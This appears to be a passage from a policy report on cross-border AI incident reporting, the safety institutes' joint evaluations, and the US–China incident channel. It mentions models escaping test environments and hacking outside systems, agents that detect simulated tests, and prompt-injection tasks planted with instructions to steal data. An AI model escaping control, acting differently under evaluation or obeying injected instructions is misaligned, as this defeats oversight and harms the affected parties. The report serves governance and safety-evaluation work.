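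Whichever account is right, Hennis is probably correct that the wiki case fell below the legal threshold. Nobody died, no infrastructure stopped and no serious property damage is known. The Code of Practice says that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. It also expects companies to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, but it doesn't expect them to report near misses.

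It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of that question, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about the answer. The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were and where the EU was affected, and on 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open within the month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

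The Act does not require the Commission or member states to share these reports outside the EU. It allows them to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A ministry in Kenya or Brazil that uses the same model would depend on the company or the EU choosing to tell it about an incident. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has acknowledged that such incidents are often international. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), she says the EU is taking the matter to the G7, the G20 and the UN.

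### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and air crashes

Governments have had to warn each other about other dangers for decades. Three systems are especially relevant.

| System | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
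| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that meets two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to cause travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation | An aircraft accident, or a serious incident that nearly became one | First notice with minimum delay, preliminary report in 30 days, final report in 12 months if possible | The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and for larger aircraft the UN's aviation agency |

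Governments adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986 in response to Chernobyl. The reactor had exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state admitted releasing it. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to warn anyone.

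The health regulations work better when a government stays silent. The WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a state to confirm them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019, and the WHO asked for details the next day. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, but they might have taken even longer if the WHO had lacked the power to ask.

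The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that governments had published final reports for fewer than six in ten investigations of aviation accidents from 2018 to 2023. Still, a great strength of the system is that under Annex 13 the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. Courts and regulators can decide separately who was to blame.

### What carries over to AI

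The trigger in the health regulations suits AI better than the EU's definition of a serious incident. A state has to notify the WHO of a dangerous new virus before it knows how many people the virus will kill. An equivalent rule for AI would apply when an event could plausibly cause serious harm in another country and the government there could act on a warning. Twenty-four hours is a reasonable limit for the first notice, provided that the state only has to report what it knows. The nuclear convention also has a useful requirement that each state name a contact point that is available at all hours.

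A nuclear accident has an exact location, and the wind determines which countries are in danger. An AI incident is harder to locate, because a company may have its headquarters in California, run a model in data centres in Ireland and Singapore, and sell access to it in a hundred countries. The duty to warn should therefore fall on the state with legal authority over the developer, because that state can demand the facts. A state where damage appears should have the right, as the WHO does, to ask questions and get a quick answer.

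Aviation has a rule that could serve as an example for AI systems used in many countries. The state where an aircraft was designed must pass on mandatory safety instructions to the states where aircraft of that type are registered. Flaws in AI can be easier to fix, because a developer that keeps control of its model can often repair every copy within hours. But nobody knows who holds all the copies of an open-weight model, so a government that learned of a serious flaw in one would usually have to warn the public.

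Radiation can reveal a nuclear accident even when those responsible say nothing. AI incidents release no radiation, but victims and independent researchers sometimes notice signs of them, as they did with RubyGems. Companies that rent out compute could also provide evidence. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, has proposed that these companies report internationally, mainly to catch developers who spread the training of a large model across several countries to avoid regulation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) also describes his suggestion that they report only metadata where possible, to protect their customers' secrets. Such reports would help identify hidden training projects, but would be less likely to catch an AI escape that used little computing power.

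### A model that escapes for an hour

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The model gets out of the test environment and onto the internet. It does no damage, and engineers stop it within an hour.

Under the OECD's definitions this is a near miss, and therefore a hazard rather than an incident, because there was no harm. It is a serious hazard if the model could plausibly have killed someone or caused comparable damage, which depends on how capable the model is, and outsiders may not know that. The company could submit the OECD's form, which is voluntary, and choose "serious hazard" as the severity. It would have to name a type of harm, although none occurred, but could leave out the name of the model.

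The escape is not a serious incident under the AI Act either, so the company has no legal duty to report it, even if the Act applies to a model still in testing. The Code of Practice might require a report within five days if the escape counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, for instance because the model copied its own weights to an outside server. Otherwise the company only has to consider the near miss in its risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would expect the company to share the lesson voluntarily.

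The older systems are stricter. If a model were radioactive material, the nuclear convention might require a warning while the model was loose, since harm could have crossed a border, but perhaps not an hour later. The health regulations require notification when an event meets two of four tests. This event was certainly unusual, and it risked spreading abroad, at least until the engineers stopped it. If an accident had been highly likely, aviation authorities would treat the event as a serious incident and investigate it even though nobody was hurt.

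Whether the state should warn others depends mainly on how sure the engineers are that the incident is over. If complete records show that the model copied nothing and left nothing behind, foreign governments have nothing urgent to do. It would be enough to send other safety institutes a confidential report within a few weeks so they could check their own test environments for the same weakness. If the records have gaps, the state should warn others within a day, because a copy of the model or a stolen password might still be in use.

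### Why a state may stay silent

A government may know that a warning would help other countries and still not send one. Let B be what the state gains from reporting, such as help with the problem, a reputation for honesty, and warnings from others in return. Let H be the harm that the report prevents in other countries. Let C be the harm to the reporting state, such as a fall in an important company's share price, embarrassment, or a hint to rivals about what its models can do.

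Suppose reporting an incident gives a state a benefit B, gives the rest of the world a benefit H, and does the reporting state harm C. A state that considers only its own interests reports if B is greater than C, but the world as a whole gains whenever B + H is greater than C. For illustration, let B = 2, H = 20 and C = 5. The state stays silent because 2 is less than 5, although its report would have produced a net gain of 17 for the world. If confidentiality reduces C to 1, the state reports.

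Warning other states can hurt the country that gives the warning. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and their government told the WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that the world was punishing it for its good science. Similarly, if a country's AI company admitted that a model had escaped, foreign governments might ban the company's products while a rival that had kept quiet about the same problem went on selling.

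A promise of confidentiality encourages a state to report only if the state believes the promise will be kept. Suppose the state loses 1 if the report stays secret and 5 if it leaks. If the probability of a leak is q, the expected loss is 1 + 4q, which is less than the benefit of 2 only if q is below a quarter. A report to a few institutes might meet that condition, but a detailed report to 190 governments would not. Confidentiality also reduces H, because fewer people receive the warning. But even if it halved H to 10, the world would gain 11, compared with nothing if the state stayed silent.

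Punishing silence could also work, but only if others are likely to discover it. The state in the example is better off by 3 if it says nothing. If it has a one in five chance of being found out, the penalty would have to exceed 15 to outweigh that gain. Governments have rarely imposed heavy penalties on each other for failing to warn, so it is usually more practical to lower C, or to raise B by giving reporting states better access to other states' warnings.

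The example assumes the state already knows about the incident, but the company has to tell it first, and the company makes much the same calculation about whether to disclose. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything in public. A treaty between governments would achieve little if national laws let companies hide incidents from their own governments.

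### Confidential reports or public ones

The best evidence for confidential reporting comes from American aviation. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and passes the lessons on. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports, most of them about events the authorities would probably never have heard of otherwise.

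AI companies could learn from this, but anonymity would protect them less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of companies that build frontier models. Experts who read that an unnamed developer's most advanced model had escaped from a hacking test could narrow the developer down to a few companies. Protection for AI companies would have to come mostly from limits on who may read a report and what a regulator may do with it.

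There are strong arguments for public reporting. People whose systems a model has entered need to know so that they can check for damage and perhaps claim compensation. Voters cannot judge whether a regulator is doing its job if every failure is secret. Publicity also helps outsiders notice patterns. After the RubyGems case became known, OpenAI disclosed further examples of models behaving in unexpected ways and announced a new internal system for reporting them faster. Public pressure may well have contributed, though regulators and OpenAI's own staff were also scrutinizing the company at the time.

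A sensible system would use both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting for the United States, and the same mixture could work between countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Near misses could be reported to safety institutes in confidence, without penalties for honest mistakes. Serious incidents should be made public once the immediate danger has passed, with a deadline so that disclosure cannot be delayed indefinitely. In either case, companies should tell victims at once. Reporting a deliberate or reckless act should not protect anyone from penalties for it, and anyone who hides important facts should lose their protection.

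This has two drawbacks. Some companies will stay silent about near misses that they fear could later count as serious, which is a reason to define "serious" more precisely than either the OECD or the EU has done. The public will also never learn about some embarrassing near misses, but this is worth accepting because without confidentiality, governments probably wouldn't learn about most of them either.

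### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants the G20 to agree to during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

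The guardrail on disclosure covers risks and incidents, so it could in principle cover the escaped model, which no existing rule does. But so far it is only one sentence, with no definition of an incident, no deadline and no named recipient. It puts the duty on developers and does not set out what governments owe each other. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those that could not interpret a technical warning on their own.

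Britain is asking other countries for more than its own law requires. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A separate bill would make essential services such as hospitals and power companies report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government would then learn if an AI system attacked a hospital, but not if a developer had lost control of an AI system the week before. Extending the 24-hour deadline to frontier developers would give Britain a working example to show the rest of the G20.

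The larger difficulty is that a compact without the United States and China would cover few of the companies that have incidents to report. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries to take part. Both are in the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block a strict text. The United States has so far preferred voluntary measures, and in September it announced a separate incident channel with China. Britain's best chance may be a modest first version with a common definition that includes serious near misses, a contact point in each country, and a first notice within 24 hours, with no requirement to state the cause or admit fault.

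## How safety institutes share test methods and results

AI safety institutes have exchanged test methods and some results since 2024. The exchanges began with an agreement between Britain and the United States, the first two countries to set up such institutes.

### The US–UK memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told the UK Parliament (2024) that she and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two countries' AI safety institutes planned to do together. They would develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information "across the breadth of their activities".

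All of this was voluntary. The summary lists what the institutes "intend to" do and mentions no deadline, joint budget or penalty. Any sharing must also comply with national laws and contracts. Contracts are probably the more restrictive condition, since a developer whose agreement with the British institute requires confidentiality could stop that institute from sharing its findings with the American one.

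The institutes did more than they had agreed to in the memorandum. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on both. The companies had given both institutes access to the models, so neither institute had to rely on the other's access. Britain also made agreements on AI safety research with Canada in May 2024 and with Singapore that November.

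### Ten members and a new name

The wider network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries "at all levels of development". The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes.

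In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator; the United States had been the first chair. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year, and the change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The network's purpose also narrowed, from suggesting ways to reduce the risks of AI, as its founders had wanted, to measuring what AI can do so that businesses and the public can trust it.

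In 2026, the network has mainly produced documents. In February, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of consensus among members. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the results are. The paper left five questions open, including what evaluators should share.

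Members of the network, now known as NAAIMES, met again in India that month and in Seoul in July, when they completed their first guidance document. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators on tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps), attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. These omitted tests would reveal the most about the risks of hacking or biological weapons. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

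### Three institutes, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests, aimed more at improving methods than at judging particular models. The first, reported in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests and compared their scores. One test consisted of school mathematics problems, and another checked reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up.

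| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after correction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes exchanged their code and the model's full answers to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final number in different ways. Once they fixed these differences, their scores were within two points of each other.

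The reading scores differed for another reason. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the British testers had given it basic instructions and no examples. Neither approach was wrong, since the British score shows roughly what a casual user would get and the American score is closer to the best the model can do. The gap of more than nine points came entirely from these choices, so a treaty that set a limit on a test score would also have to specify how to run the test.

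In its 2026 guidance, NAAIMES advises institutes that want to compare models to always grade the answers in the same way. It allows them to vary the prompts to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

The American institute ran a third test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, and this gap led to the next exercise.

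### Ten languages

In the second exercise, in early 2025, the members tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they divided the work. The members translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only some of the prompts into certain languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to grade the answers. People at each institute then checked the grades in the languages they knew.

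The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Their weakest area was jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 points lower.

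The automated grader was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Since most languages were within 10 to 15% of English, an institute that relied on the automated grader alone could easily have mistaken a grading error for a difference in safety.

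Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, noticed that one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

The exercise also covered cybersecurity. France supplied a test it had developed for internal use, and Britain ran it on Mistral Large, collecting about 130,000 answers. Japan and South Korea translated the cybersecurity tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that agreeing on the instructions beforehand saved time that had gone into reconciling results in the first exercise.

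### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

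The two models that acted as agents passed on average about 46% and 23% of the tasks. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not use its tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed during execution. A few agents seemed to realise that the situation was simulated, which makes it harder to know how they would behave in real use. The two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

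Britain led the other strand, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two models on hacking challenges from two public collections, of 40 and 79 tasks, to learn which settings change the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

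Whether an agent solved a task often depended partly on chance. Each agent attempted every task ten times. In the larger collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would probably have been enough here. The multilingual test and the fraud strand both reported only one run for each model and language, so small differences in their results deserve little weight.

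### What passes between institutes

The institutes have exchanged code, translations, grading guides and the models' complete answers. They sometimes share unpublished material too, such as France's internal test. They also share scores, but those in the joint reports are on public tests or on models that anyone can use. The first two exercises used only open-weight models. Seah and colleagues included at least one closed model but did not name it, so a government could not use the result to decide whether to buy that model.

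Members of the network do not appear to share access to unreleased models with each other. An institute cannot pass on access that a company has given it, and nothing in the founding statement gives a member the right to see a model that another member is testing. Companies could, however, share test results voluntarily. Scale AI, which tests models for other firms, announced a partnership with the American institute that would let developers test a model once and share the results with the network "if desired". It is unclear whether any developer has done so.

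Urgent findings are shared in other ways. Britain, for example, learned of the 2026 cryptographic weaknesses through intelligence channels. Kenya and Singapore belong to the same network of institutes as Britain, but no public account mentions either country learning of the weaknesses early.

### What Kenya gives and gets

If every EU state counts as represented, the network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and China are among the 158 outside it. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a high-income country.

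*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to describe what each member did. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated them into Kiswahili, and helped analyse the hacking attempts. In return they got co-author credit, experience, and a chance to include risks that matter in Kenya in an international test. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own system and graded them by its own rules.

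Adan and colleagues use the term "control gap" for when a country contributes a great deal to an evaluation but cannot decide what to test, repeat the test on next year's model, or carry on if its partners lose interest. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of each exercise.

Adan and colleagues give good evidence that the division of labour leaves some members dependent, but poverty does not fully explain this. Canada, like Kenya, did not run any models, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted to. Adan and colleagues also point out that in the third exercise the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little say over the graders. In the second exercise, however, the worst result was for Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leaders.

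Kenya could in principle repeat at least part of the second exercise without anyone's permission, because the models are open-weight and Singapore published the prompts and the software. It would need chips and engineers, but not necessarily many. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition with about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by an American foundation. Its project was one of the two most independent among the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied. Testing a frontier model as an agent would cost far more, and testing a closed model would still require its developer's cooperation.

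### What everyone else can read

A government outside the network can read its reports and use its free software, but specialists wrote the reports for other specialists. A minister would learn more from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and China are among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The UN's scientific panel has a similar task.

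The report is valuable to a country with no institute. Its readers can learn, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They can also learn that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which is a good reason to doubt a score that suggests a model is safe.

The review cannot serve as a warning system. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and the shorter updates between editions are far too slow for an emergency. Because it covers published research, it also cannot include what companies and governments keep secret, such as the results of the NSA's tests. A health ministry cannot use it to find out whether the particular chatbot it is about to buy gives safe advice in Hausa or Quechua. That requires testing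 the chatbot, and the ministry may have no one able to do it.

### A small group or every country

Secrecy is one reason to keep a group small. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18% with ten members and about 98% with 193. A small group can also work faster. During the first exercise, the technical staff of three institutes met every week, which would be hard to arrange for 193 countries, many of which have no institute.

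Leaks are a valid concern for unreleased models and details of how to attack them, but the network's joint tests have involved little such material. Most of their material was public from the start or soon afterwards, so fear of leaks is a poor reason to exclude a country. The need for speed is a better reason, but it limits how many institutes can lead a test more than how many can take part, since dozens of teams could translate prompts and grade answers in parallel.

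Universal membership would have advantages. People everywhere use the same few models, and safeguards that work in English may fail in a language not spoken in any member country. A country that has helped design a test is also more likely to trust the result. But a body of 193 governments would probably need consensus, and any of them could delay a test that embarrassed one of its companies. Developers would also share less with it. The institutes that know most would then keep exchanging their important findings elsewhere, leaving the universal body with little to discuss.

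The network could avoid most of these problems by opening only its joint tests to non-members. Any country with a competent team could contribute a language or a set of tasks, and receive the full results and enough computing power to repeat its own part. Unreleased models and dangerous details would stay in bilateral agreements, where they mostly are already. India would be an obvious first addition because it has its own AI safety institute, and the network has already tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member.

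## The US–China channel for AI incidents

China does not belong to the network of safety institutes, so China and the United States need another way to share safety information. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The dialogue dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days after Bessent's proposal and had agreed to the channel by the end of the visit.

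### Two texts

The White House released its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published a list of eight points on 26 September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reprints the list in full. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses from both documents.

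| Clause | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
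| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The obvious difference is the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses its term for all AI. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so in a dispute an official could argue that the escape of an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident". It would be safer to agree on one definition for both languages.

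Both texts are non-binding, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a planned U.S. proposal, which suggests that the two presidents had agreed on the idea and left the terms for later.

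The Chinese text also promises a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces "as soon as possible". Keeping military crisis communication separate from the AI channel makes sense because a quarrel between the militaries is then less likely to shut down both. But if an AI system on a warship malfunctioned, officials would have to decide which channel to use while the ship was still doing something dangerous.

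### What happened in November

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported his view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

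Sharing test practice should be the easier half. Much of it is the kind of general knowledge Thurnherr would share by default, and the network of safety institutes has already published guidance that Chinese researchers can read.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two leaders still used different terms for the technology. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not mention the incident channel or the exchange of test practice.

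The most striking result was an unwritten agreement on military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts.

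It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session or whether the incident channel is working yet. The two presidents have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a working channel needs

Most of the work remains after the United States and China agree to have a channel. Officials need answers to at least six questions before they can rely on it, and older agreements offer examples of possible answers.

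| Element | Public by early December 2026 | An older example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly: "serious incidents" | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon (US–Soviet agreement, 1971) |
| Named operators | No | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, with staff on duty at all hours (1987) |
| Deadline | Only that warnings should be "prompt" | "Immediately" (1971) |
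| Authentication | No | Coding tapes that each country delivered through its embassy (1963) |
| Duty to reply | No | A first reply to the World Health Organization within 24 hours (2005) |
| Rules on using what is learned | No | Air accident investigations only to prevent further accidents (Annex 13) |

The closest thing to a definition of the trigger comes from before the summit. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. This would exclude trivial cases, but each government would decide for itself which incidents threaten whose security. If only threats to the sender's own security count, the trigger would also miss the cases that matter most to the other country. A trigger modelled on the health regulations, based on plausible harm in the other country, would include them.

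Messages are harder to authenticate than they were during the Cold War because AI can imitate an official's voice and writing. A model that has broken into a government network could also conceivably send a false message or delete a real one. The channel therefore needs equipment disconnected from ordinary networks and a second route, such as an embassy, for officers to confirm messages.

Negotiators are most likely to neglect the rules on how each country may use the other's warnings. The US government might respond to a Chinese warning by banning the products of the company involved, and China's intelligence services might try to exploit a weakness described in an American warning. A promise to use warnings only for defence would be hard to enforce, but a country that broke it would stop receiving them.

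### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cables, machines and coding tapes for a direct line. The line opened that August, and operators tested it every hour. The governments chose text because it gave each side time to translate and think.

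The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were there. An AI incident could cause the same confusion. If a model escapes from an American company and breaks into a Chinese power grid, Chinese engineers may be able to trace the intrusion to the United States but not to tell whether anyone ordered it.

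In other ways the hotline is a poor model. It connected leaders who already knew there was a crisis, whereas the first job of an AI channel would be to alert the other side to something it has not noticed. The message would also contain technical details, such as which passwords to change, that few presidents could explain. The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 and the risk reduction centres of 1987 are better precedents because they had trained staff handle routine notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for warnings about cyber incidents. Washington used them in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

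### Lines that went unanswered

American experience with China is less encouraging. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere.

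One reason for the silence is that Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so encourage them to do it. Another is that a Chinese officer has little authority to discuss a crisis until the leadership has settled its position, so it may be safer for him not to answer.

The suspicion about American patrols applies less to AI accidents, since a warning about an escaped model does not help American ships patrol near the Chinese coast. The lack of authority is just as much of a problem. A partial solution is to design the channel so that the person who receives a warning can acknowledge it without permission. An automatic receipt, followed within a day by a short technical answer, would require far less of a duty officer than arranging a conversation between ministers.

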